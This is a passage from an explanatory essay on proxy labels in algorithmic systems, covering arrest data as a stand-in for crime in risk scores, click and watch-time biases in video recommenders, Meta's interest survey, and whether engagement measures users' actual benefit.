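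Arrests misrepresent crime in different ways for different offences. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs. Yet police arrest Black Americans for drug offences at more than twice the rate of White Americans. Many researchers considered arrests for violent crime more trustworthy, partly because officers have less discretion over them.

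*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined this assumption using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The table gives the percentage of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
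|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For assault and robbery, police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Much of the gap came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

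These differences would distort a risk score trained on arrests. Suppose two people, one in Nashville and one in Memphis, each have a 40% chance of committing one assault that the police learn about. At those arrest rates, their chances of being arrested are about 22% and 10%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly would rate the Nashville resident about twice as dangerous. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a score could also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because few rapes lead to an arrest. Their data cover only crimes known to the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. Some of the variation may come from how police departments keep records.

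Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated the effect on four tools in current use. They applied the tools to arrest records from Harris County, Texas, and compared people of the same sex, similar age and similar arrest history. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people, as a share of each tool's range. The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how many offences had not led to an arrest:

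crimes = arrests ÷ arrest rate

If 10% of crimes lead to an arrest, 100 arrests imply 1,000 crimes; if 5% do, they imply 2,000. After Zilka and colleagues added the missing crimes to people's histories and compared people with similar totals, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. The gap was larger for a score covering all crimes than for a related score covering only violent ones. They thought this was probably due to drug and drink-driving offences.

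Their exact figures are uncertain because they applied national arrest rates to one county. They also had no data on which individuals had committed the unrecorded crimes, so they had to assume how those crimes were distributed. The gap between Black and White people persisted when they varied their assumptions, but their results for Hispanic people changed too much to be reliable.

### A better label

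The most direct remedy is to train the model on something closer to the target, as Obermeyer and the manufacturer did. But the new label can have a weaker form of the same flaw. A chronic condition enters the records only after a diagnosis, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so a count of recorded conditions may still understate their needs. There may be no better label for crime, since nobody records every offence.

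If measuring the true outcome is expensive, developers can measure it for a small group. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, suggest using such a sample to compare models even when it is too small to train one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used a small sample to compare the three labels from the Obermeyer study. The researchers computed a metric for each label and race on 1,024 patients, balanced by race and making up 3% of the available data, and concluded that a sample this small was enough to identify the least biased label. The method can only rank labels that have already been recorded, so even the least biased one may be a poor measure of need.

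### Fewer inputs

A developer who cannot replace the label can sometimes measure the intended concept better by giving the model less information. In the cost example, a model can predict cost perfectly only if its inputs indicate a patient's access to care. Suppose the inputs indicate need but not access, and the two groups are equally large at every level of need. The best prediction of cost is then 0.875 × need for everyone, and the system would admit patients from both groups at the same need, about 6.9. It would predict cost less accurately but rank patients correctly by need.

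Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that leaving out an input generally improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, that input rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. They illustrate this with a model in which past arrests depend on both past crimes and how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again.

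In the version of their model where the neighbourhood has no effect on crime and every other link has a strength of 0.4, the predictions correlate with what happens next as follows.

| Inputs | Correlation with future arrests | Correlation with future crime |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Adding the neighbourhood makes the model score much better on its label but removes most of its value for predicting crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a similar effect in a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data. They trained one model to predict future costs from 150 inputs and another to predict them from only the 128 that described current health. At every program size they tried, using the smaller model enrolled more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

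It is hard to know which inputs to leave out, because developers can calculate how an input relates to arrests but usually have to assume how it relates to crime. If people in heavily policed areas did commit more crimes than others with the same record, leaving out the neighbourhood could make predictions of crime less accurate.

Inputs can also reveal a person's group without naming it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels did more harm in datasets whose inputs gave strong clues to group membership. In a COMPAS dataset with weaker clues, even the largest label bias tested did not significantly affect the paper's fairness measure.

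Text can give very strong clues about a person's gender. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and created a biased label by adding points for men and subtracting points for women. They then trained models on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Gender was not an input, but a model could use the embeddings to pick out the woman from a random pair of one man and one woman 99.6% of the time. When the bonus and penalty averaged one point each, a model would add about 1.8 points to the gap between the male and female versions of the same application.

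Removing names and pronouns often leaves other signs of gender. Isley and colleagues instead had a language model score each application on hundreds of criteria that experts chose, such as coursework, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. Models trained on those scores selected higher-quality groups of students with smaller gender disparities. But if the criteria omit a relevant quality that is more common among women, for example, a model can be biased even when its labels are not. Because the researchers added the bias themselves, the experiment also cannot show how well the method handles the less regular biases of real evaluators.

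### Several labels and a latent variable

Developers can also combine several imperfect labels into an estimate of the latent variable behind them. Kraus and Kern (2024), in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, use structural equation models, which assume that each indicator follows a formula such as:

indicator = baseline + loading × health + error

The loading measures how strongly the indicator is related to health. Kraus and Kern build on work by Boeschoten and colleagues, who combined health and cost measures in this way and allowed the errors in each measure to differ between racial groups.

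In the cost example, suppose such a model also includes an index of blood tests that equals need in both groups. Each extra point on the index goes with an extra 1.0 of cost in group A but only 0.75 in group B, so the model can detect that cost relates to need differently in the two groups. But if poor access also lowers the index by 25% in group B, cost and the index rise one for one in both groups, and the data look exactly as if group B needed less care. At least one indicator therefore has to relate to need in the same way in both groups, and the developers need outside knowledge to identify it.

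The choice of measurement model also matters. In simulations with 1,000 patients each, Kraus and Kern compared a single model with separate models for each racial group. The separate models gave both groups the same average, which erased any real difference in health between them. The single model produced smaller errors within the groups and better-calibrated risk scores, but it assumes that every indicator means the same thing in both groups, and that assumption fails for cost.

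### Assumptions about the missing outcomes

Another approach is to write down how the true outcome turns into the recorded one. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for proxy labels based on causal diagrams. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) expresses assumptions about how labels become biased as probabilistic rules in a programming language, so that a model can account for the bias when it learns from the labels. Its examples include loan applications.

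Suppose past lenders recorded 40% of the applicants in one group as creditworthy. If they wrongly rejected 20% of the creditworthy applicants and made no other mistakes, the true share is 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 50%. If they wrongly rejected 40% of them, the true share is 67%. The lenders' records are the same in both cases, so the accuracy of the correction depends on the assumed error rate.

Analysts who don't know the error rate can at least work out how large it would have to be to change their conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this in 2020 for COMPAS, which appears calibrated across Black and White defendants when the outcome is a new arrest. They assumed that some White defendants had reoffended without being caught and that the records of Black defendants were complete. In the worst case, where all the uncaught White reoffenders had a score of 8, 20 of them would be enough for COMPAS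 to fail the calibration test. Thirty would be enough even if no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score were missing from the records.

The same uncertainty affects accuracy. When police later rearrest one White defendant but not another, COMPAS ranks the rearrested defendant as higher risk about 69% of the time. If a further 12% of White defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, COMPAS could rank a reoffender above a non-reoffender anywhere from 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, to 84%. Analysts can narrow that range only by making assumptions about which offenders escape arrest.

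## Does a click or a long viewing time show interest?

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles or products each user sees, also depend on proxy labels. Their developers want to know what interests people, but can only record engagement, meaning behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. Clicks and viewing time are the most plentiful because users produce them without rating anything, but both depend only partly on interest.

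### Where an item appears

People can only click on what they have seen. A simple model of clicks therefore multiplies two probabilities:

P(click) = P(seen at that position) × P(attractive)

P(attractive) is the chance that a user who sees an item clicks on it. Suppose an item with a P(attractive) of 0.2 is in a slot that users see 90% of the time, and an item with a P(attractive) of 0.4 is in a slot that they see 30% of the time. The less attractive item has a click rate of 18% (0.9 × 0.2), and the more attractive one 12% (0.3 × 0.4). A system that ranks items by click rate would keep the less attractive item on top, where it would keep getting more clicks.

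Early evidence for this point came from eye tracking. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked Cornell students to answer ten questions using Google, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York, and recorded which results they looked at. In the first phase, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the top two results about equally often and at lower results less. Attention dropped again after the fifth or sixth result because students usually had to scroll to see the rest.

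The students clicked on the first result far more often than on the second, although they usually saw both. The first result might have been better, so the researchers asked other people to judge how relevant the results looked. In a second phase, with usable recordings of 16 students, they secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others.

In Google's normal order, when students clicked on only one of the top two results, they chose the first in 19 of the 20 cases where the judges preferred it and in 5 of the 7 where the judges preferred the second. With the two results swapped, they still chose the top one in 10 of the 17 cases where the judges preferred the one below. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people trust a search engine's order. The simple formula omits this trust because it assumes that an item is equally attractive in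 every slot.

Relevance still affected which results students clicked. When the researchers reversed the results, students clicked less often, and the average position of a clicked result moved down the list from 2.66 to 4.03. But the results they clicked were less relevant than in the other conditions, so a click also depends on the available alternatives.

### Correcting for position

Joachims and colleagues proposed treating clicks as comparisons between results. If a student clicks on the third result but not the second, they have probably seen both, since people mostly read from the top. The click is evidence that the third looked more relevant than the second. In the first phase, such comparisons matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 90% for agreement between two judges. The method worked about equally well on the reversed lists. In *Query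 Chains*, Radlinski and Joachims later trained a working search engine on preferences derived from clicks, and its rankings were better than those of an engine that did not learn from users.

Some comparisons between clicked and unclicked results are less trustworthy than their agreement with the judges suggests. One rule assumes that a clicked result is better than an unclicked result immediately below it. It matched the judges 84% of the time in the first phase. But Google usually puts the better result higher, so the rule would have matched them 62% of the time even if a person had always clicked the first result without reading any. On the reversed lists, the rule matched the judges only 70% of the time.

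Another correction is inverse propensity weighting, which *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) lists among the main methods for dealing with biased data in recommender systems. For clicks, this means dividing the click rate by the probability that users saw the slot. In the example above, 18% ÷ 0.9 = 20% and 12% ÷ 0.3 = 40%, which puts the more attractive item first.

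To use this method, developers have to estimate how often users see each slot. They can randomly move items between slots and compare the click rates. The item with an appeal of 0.2 would have a click rate of 18% in the upper slot and 6% in the lower one, so users must see the upper slot three times as often. While the experiment runs, some users get a worse ranking. The estimates are also unreliable for slots that few people see. If users see a slot 1% of the time, each click there counts as 100, and a few chance clicks can change the ranking.

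### A click comes before the content

Even after a correction for position, a click only shows that the item looked attractive. Users click before they read or watch the item, so they judge it by its headline, thumbnail or summary. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two videos. The one with an accurate title gets 100 clicks, and 80 of those viewers like it. The other has a misleading title and gets 200 clicks, but only 40 of those viewers like it. A ranking by clicks would put the video with the misleading title first.

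YouTube (2021) gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The title and thumbnail of a video suggest that it contains footage, but it shows a person in a room talking about the match. The next recommendation is another fan talking. The user clicks on one video after another before finding the footage, so this frustrating search produces more clicks than finding it right away would have.

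The problem is smaller when the preview describes the content well. In the second phase of their study, Joachims and colleagues also had judges assess the web pages themselves. The comparisons derived from clicks matched the judgements of the summaries 83% of the time and those of the pages 78% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

Beel (2015), in *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps*, found a correlation of 0.78 between click rates and user ratings in a system that recommended research papers. Clicks may be a good measure of interest there because the title of a research paper usually describes its content. A video maker who earns money from views has more reason to choose a misleading title.

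Jannach and Jugovac (2019), in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, reviewed field tests and concluded that a click rate can measure attention or interest but not whether users liked an article after opening it. They also describe a test at Google News in which a new method raised the click rate on recommendations by around 30% for relatively active users. Total clicks on the page did not rise, because the recommendations took clicks from other parts of it. Someone looking only at the recommendations might have concluded that readers had become more interested in the news.

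### YouTube's move to viewing time

In March 2012, YouTube stopped choosing recommended videos by the number of clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old method to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. YouTube explained in a later post that the old system rewarded videos for attracting clicks, even if viewers then stopped watching. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views With Updated Search* dates that post to August and reports that YouTube later changed its search rankings too.

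In an interview with WNYC Studios, Cristos Goodrow, who ran YouTube's search and recommendations, compared the change to shopping for a camera. He said that a salesperson usually tells customers which camera most people buy, but that it would be more useful to know how much buyers liked the camera afterwards. According to Jannach and Jugovac, YouTube had also tried a compromise, a "long" click rate that counted a click only if the user then watched a certain fraction of the video.

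The two measures can give very different rankings. *Beyond Views* (2017) compared YouTube videos' total views with their total viewing time, using videos that people had shared on Twitter. The two rankings correlated at 0.48 among videos in the top 50 on either list, but at only 0.08 for the top 500. Some of this disagreement comes from the selection, which includes videos that are high on one list even if they are low on the other. The rankings agreed much better for music, with a correlation of 0.80 for the top 100.

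After the March change, views on YouTube fell by almost 20% in one day. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes how nervous this made the company, which had judged itself by views. Goodrow told Businessworld that viewing time later rose and most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles started to disappear. The rise in viewing time is weak evidence that people found more interesting videos, since YouTube had just begun to select videos for viewing time. The decline of misleading thumbnails and titles is more relevant, though the claim comes from the company itself.

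### Longer videos collect more viewing time

Viewers can spend ten minutes on a ten-minute video, but they would have to replay a ten-second video many times to spend that long on it. *Alleviating Video-Length Effect for Micro-video Recommendation* (2023) found that average viewing time rose almost linearly with video length on the Chinese platforms Kuaishou and WeChat Channels. Zhan and colleagues also found that viewing time rose with length in a sample of more than 20 billion Kuaishou records. Kuaishou's recommendations shifted towards longer videos over 11 months, and Zhan and colleagues attribute this shift to the platform's goal of increasing viewing time.

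Dividing viewing time by length gives the share of the video that the user watched, but this favours short videos. Take one person's views of two videos:

| Video | Length | Viewing time | Share watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 100% |
| Cooking lesson | 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 50% |

The person spent longer watching the cooking lesson but watched a larger share of the joke. We can't tell from the table which one interested them more.

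Zhan and colleagues instead compared each view with views of videos of similar length. They grouped Kuaishou's videos by length and converted each viewing time into a percentile within its group. For example, if 60 seconds is longer than 80% of views of two-minute videos, a 60-second view of a two-minute video gets a score of 80. Their model learns to predict this percentile, then converts the prediction back into seconds to rank the videos.

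A version with 30 length groups raised total viewing time by 0.75% compared with a model that predicted seconds directly, in a 24-hour live test where each model served 5% of Kuaishou's users. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. The test supports the method as a way to predict and increase viewing time, but gives little evidence that users found the videos more interesting.

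A platform could use the percentiles themselves to measure interest, but it would then have to assume that people are, on average, equally interested in short and long videos. If viewers prefer longer videos, the percentiles will hide that preference, just as separate health models for each racial group hid real differences.

A video's length also limits how much interest a viewer can show. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) analyses this by asking how long a person would have watched if the video had not ended. Ignoring replays, the relationship is:

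viewing time = whichever is shorter, the time the person would have watched or the length of the video

Two people who finish a ten-second video both record ten seconds of viewing time, even if one would have watched for 15 seconds and the other for five minutes. The paper proves that no formula applied to viewing time alone can recover their true interest. Pupils at the top of the test scale caused the same problem for teachers' value-added scores.

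### Watching without liking

Many short-video feeds start each video automatically, so users don't click to choose one. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) calls the click rate a misleading proxy for satisfaction in these feeds. Platforms rely on viewing time instead, and *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, 2026) describes it as the primary engagement signal for short videos.

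Autoplay distorts viewing time too, because a video may keep playing while the user talks to someone or looks away from the phone. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a 2025 description of how Facebook ranks videos, lists the number of automatically advanced videos a user has watched among the signals for predicting viewing time. The prediction may therefore depend partly on a person's habit of letting videos run.

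People also need time to find out that they dislike something. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) calls this "noisy watching". If someone takes four seconds to reject any video, they will watch 80% of a five-second video they dislike.

Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) discuss these ambiguities on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, in *Mend the Measurement Gap*. A long view may come from enjoyment, passive viewing or inattention, while a short one may mean that the user disliked the video or quickly got what they wanted. The researchers use a model to predict behaviour from the video's length, the user's habits and the viewing session, and then look for signs of preference in the behaviour that these don't explain. Predicted viewing time rose as videos got longer, but the resulting viewing score stayed roughly flat. The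 approach can also remove real signs of preference, for example if some users watch for longer because they enjoy more of the videos.

### Meta's True Interest Survey

A platform can also ask people whether a video interests them. In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey for Facebook Reels, the company's short-video feed. Meta randomly chooses some viewing sessions and asks the user one question about a video they have just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day.

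People who answer surveys may differ from people who ignore them, so Meta weights the answers to correct for nonresponse and uneven sampling. Suppose heavy users make up half of all users but give 80% of the answers. If 70% of their answers and 40% of everyone else's are favourable, the raw result is 64% favourable. Weighting the two groups equally reduces it to 55%.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), another study from Meta, used the same question on a large social media platform and received 58,872 answers from 18 countries. The study weighted the answers to account for age, region, activity and how long people had used the platform. Such weights cannot correct for differences that the company doesn't record. For example, if people in a bad mood dismiss the survey, the results may look too favourable.

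Meta checked its older rules for inferring users' interests against the survey answers. Users said that 48.3% of the videos the rules picked out as interesting matched their interests (precision). The rules picked out only 45.4% of all the videos that users said matched their interests (recall).

Meta then simplified the survey answers to two categories and trained a small model on them. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's predictions of user behaviour and new information about users and videos. Its precision was 63.2%, its recall was 66.1%, and its accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 59.5% accuracy for the older rules.

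These percentages imply that users found about 39% of the surveyed videos interesting. For every 1,000 videos, the results work out roughly as follows.

| | Older rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos picked as interesting | 369 | 411 |
| Picked videos that interested the user | 178 | 260 |
| Interesting videos missed | 215 | 133 |

Picking videos at random would give a precision of 39%, so the older rules were only somewhat better than chance. A rule that called every video uninteresting would have an accuracy of 61%, slightly higher than that of the older rules, although it would be useless for recommendations. The new model is clearly better, but according to the survey, more than a third of the videos it picks do not match the user's interests.

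Meta does not explain how the older rules worked, so the 48.3% figure can't be treated as the precision of likes, viewing time or any other particular signal. The new model itself uses predictions of engagement, which may be quite informative about interest once survey answers determine how much weight each one gets.

Meta also tested the model live on more than 10 million users. The ranking modestly boosted videos with high predicted interest and demoted those with low predicted interest. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. If these changes are relative, a 5.4% rise would take a 40% share of high ratings to about 42%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says users saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

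### A single question as the yardstick

The comparison with the older rules favours the new model because Meta trained and tested it on the same kind of answers. As with the health algorithm that predicted costs, predicting a label well cannot show that the label measures the right thing. The higher survey ratings in the live test have the same limitation.

Users may also read the question more narrowly than Meta intends. Meta counts a video's mood, sound and production style as part of how well it matches someone's interests. But a user may take "your interests" to mean hobbies, and give a low rating to a funny video unrelated to them. Meta also describes the model's output as the probability that a user is "satisfied" with a video, which is a different construct. A person can be interested in a video about a war and not feel satisfied after watching it.

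Survey answers can misreport users' interest because people sometimes tap the wrong option or answer carelessly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) nonetheless states that questionnaire answers directly reflect users' "true satisfaction". Suppose 40% of videos interest users, and users answer wrongly 10% of the time whether or not a video interests them. A model that classified every video correctly would then have a measured precision of 90% and a recall of 86%. Meta could estimate the size of this error by asking some users about the same video twice. It could also ask several differently worded questions about interest and check whether the answers agree.

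Bakhshi and colleagues checked the interest question against behaviour by adding people's answers to a model that predicted whether users would return the next day. The model's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 78.2%, which was not a significant improvement. This is only weak evidence against the question's validity, since people have many reasons to return to an app and one video may matter very little. But Meta expects people to return more often when videos match their interests better, and the answers gave little support for that at the level of a single video. The check does not show whether satisfying people's interests also benefits them.

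Meta chose the question, the rules for comparison and the outcomes, and reported on its own product. The random assignment of survey sessions and the size of the live test are strengths, but Meta published the live test results without margins of error. The company acknowledges that it still needs to reduce bias in the survey and better serve people who have little history on the platform.

Behaviour remains central to the system. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists some of the significant predictions behind the ranking, including how long a person will watch a video and whether they will click on it, like it, finish it or hide it. A predicted survey answer is not listed, but the list is incomplete, so the system may still use one.

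## Does more engagement mean more value to the user?

Even a perfect measure of interest would not show whether people are better off for watching. Platforms often assume that people who are free to stop but carry on must prefer to carry on, which economists call revealed preference. Like "status = income", this is a measurement assumption. The construct is the value a user gets from the platform, the operationalization is engagement, and whatever raises one is assumed to raise the other.

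In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question whether more engagement means more value to the user. They give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been the right decision. The host can't tell what the guest wants just from how much the guest ate.

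### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model. Two selves control how a user scrolls through a stream of items, such as posts or videos: an impulsive self that reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self that thinks ahead. In the model, the reflective self's preferences define what the user really wants.

Each item appeals to the user's impulsive self with probability p, and when it does, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. After each item, the reflective self still has something to gain from another with probability q. While it does, each item is worth v on average. The user could have spent the same time on something else worth W.

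A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still gaining. This phase lasts 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W more than the alternative. In the second phase, the reflective self has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This phase lasts p ÷ (1 − p) items on average. These items are worth nothing to the user, and each costs W in lost time. Adding up the two phases gives:

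items per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and stays away if the net value would be negative.

With q = 0.8, v = 1.5 and W = 1, a visit includes five useful items on average. Each is worth 0.5 more than the alternative, for a total of 2.5. The number of unwanted items depends on p.

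| p | Useful items | Unwanted items | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | −1.5 (the user stays away) |

A platform that raised p from 0.5 to 0.7 would see visits get 22% longer and might consider the change a success, although the user's net value would fall by almost 90%. Further increases in p would keep lengthening visits until p passed about 0.71, when the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if only p changes, the content that produces the longest visits leaves the user with a net value of zero. They think this may explain why some of a platform's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

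Better content could lengthen visits by the same amount. If p stays at 0.5 and q rises from 0.8 to about 0.84, a visit also lasts 7.3 items, but the net value rises from 1.5 to about 2.2. A platform that measures only visit length cannot tell these two changes apart.

### When engagement is a sound proxy

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in the model, a platform that chooses content for engagement gives users nearly as much value as it could if few items appeal to the impulsive self and all the available content has about the same value per item. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05 and the average item is always worth 1.5, users lose at most about 0.08 per visit.

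The condition about equal value matters because more engagement can mean less value even when the impulsive self plays no part. For example, a series of instructional videos might spread a short lesson over many episodes. With p = 0, q = 0.9 and v = 1.2, a visit lasts 10 items and has a net value of 2.0, while the visit in the first row of the table is half as long and has a net value of 2.5. YouTube gives a similar example of a frustrated tennis fan who clicked on video after video in search of match highlights.

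Content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable, so a higher p is not always bad. If v in the example is 1.5 + p instead of a constant 1.5, the net value is highest when p is about 0.55. Visits then last 6.2 items and have a net value of 4.0, compared with 2.5 when p is zero. Above that point, visits keep getting longer but their value falls, so engagement would no longer be a good guide to value on this platform. When p reaches about 0.87, visits last almost 12 items and have a net value of zero.

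A drop in the number of visitors can be a warning sign. If W varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across the population, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens the average visit from six items to nine, but the share of people who visit falls from 75% to 33%. Total viewing falls by a third, which a platform that looked only at the length of visits would miss.

The model always defines value to the user by what the reflective self prefers, although a tired person may be right to want an hour of silly videos. It also assumes that users accurately predict how much a visit will be worth to them. If they are too optimistic, they may keep returning to a platform that makes them worse off.

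### An audit of Twitter's feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether a real platform, Twitter (now called X), is more like chips or salad. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten in the user's algorithmic feed, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the emotions in each tweet, reported their own feelings, and gave their stated preference by saying whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

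The table shows how tweets in the algorithmic feed differed from those in the chronological feed, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary).

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents (out-group animosity) | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
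| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Stated preference, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Stated preference, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the algorithmic feed expressed more anger than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed. For political tweets, the difference was 0.75.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. Under revealed preference, this means they valued it more, but users' ratings barely support that conclusion for tweets in general and contradict it for political tweets. The algorithm's tweets got slightly higher ratings overall, so it probably did better with other subjects.

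Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithmic feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Another version broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided. These feeds drew on only about 20 tweets per user, so a platform with far more to choose from might get different results.

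The audit captured one moment, and rating tweets one by one is different from scrolling past them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. But the researchers got similar results when the language model GPT-4 judged the tweets' emotions and politics, so those findings do not depend only on these participants' judgments.

Engagement can favour divisive posts partly because some users engage much more than others. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) asked people to click on news articles and, if they wished, highlight them, much as they might like or share a post. People with more extreme views highlighted more. In one version of the researchers' ranking, a click is worth 1 point and a highlight adds 100. If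 two articles each get 100 clicks, but readers highlight one of them 5 times and the other 20 times, the scores are 600 and 2,100. Everyone then sees the second article first because of its highlights, even though most readers highlighted neither article.

D'Ignazi and colleagues tested a ranking that strongly rewarded highlights and was personalized by political group. It led people to click on more extreme and polarized news than a ranking with neither feature did. The experiment did not measure whether people's opinions changed.

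### Paying people to leave

Researchers can also estimate a platform's value by finding out how much money people would accept to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues did this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the main figures.

The students stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers said they would later draw an amount at random and offer it to students whose answers implied they would accept it. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, because if they exaggerated they could miss an offer they wanted. TikTok users asked for an average of $55 and Instagram users for $47. About 90% of users put a positive value on keeping their account, as revealed preference would suggest.

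The researchers also asked about instead deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the same university, including the student's own. TikTok users would pay an average of $24 for this, and Instagram users $6. The average user therefore wanted compensation to leave alone but would pay for everyone to leave together, which Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap. When they asked users who felt this way why they stayed, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

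Even a perfectly reflective student could face this problem, so it differs from the conflict between two selves. In the earlier model, other people's use of the platform lowers W, the value of doing something else. At p = 0.8 and W = 1, the user stays away. If everyone else joins and W falls to 0.8, the user joins too, because the nine items in a visit are worth 7.5 in total and the same time away from the platform is worth 7.2, which gives the visit a net value of 0.3. That time away was worth 9 before the others joined, so the user gains by visiting but would have been better off if the platform had never existed.

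Users disagree a lot, which the averages don't show. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus, while 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. The two TikTok figures, 60% and 33%, are far apart, but a world without TikTok is a much bigger change than four weeks without it on campus. Only 5% of participants would prefer a world without Maps, an app with no social component, so the answers don't just reflect a general dislike of technology. College students may feel more social pressure to use these platforms than older people do.

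Surveys of regret also suggest that more engagement does not necessarily mean more value. Bursztyn and colleagues cite one in which nearly half of young adults wished that several widely used social media platforms had never been invented. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing how long people want to spend on a platform with how long they do spend there. In their model, the difference is the number of unwanted items, which make up one in six items when p is 0.5 and almost one in three when p is 0.7. But a platform could eliminate regret by driving everyone away, so the lowest regret does not necessarily mean the highest value.

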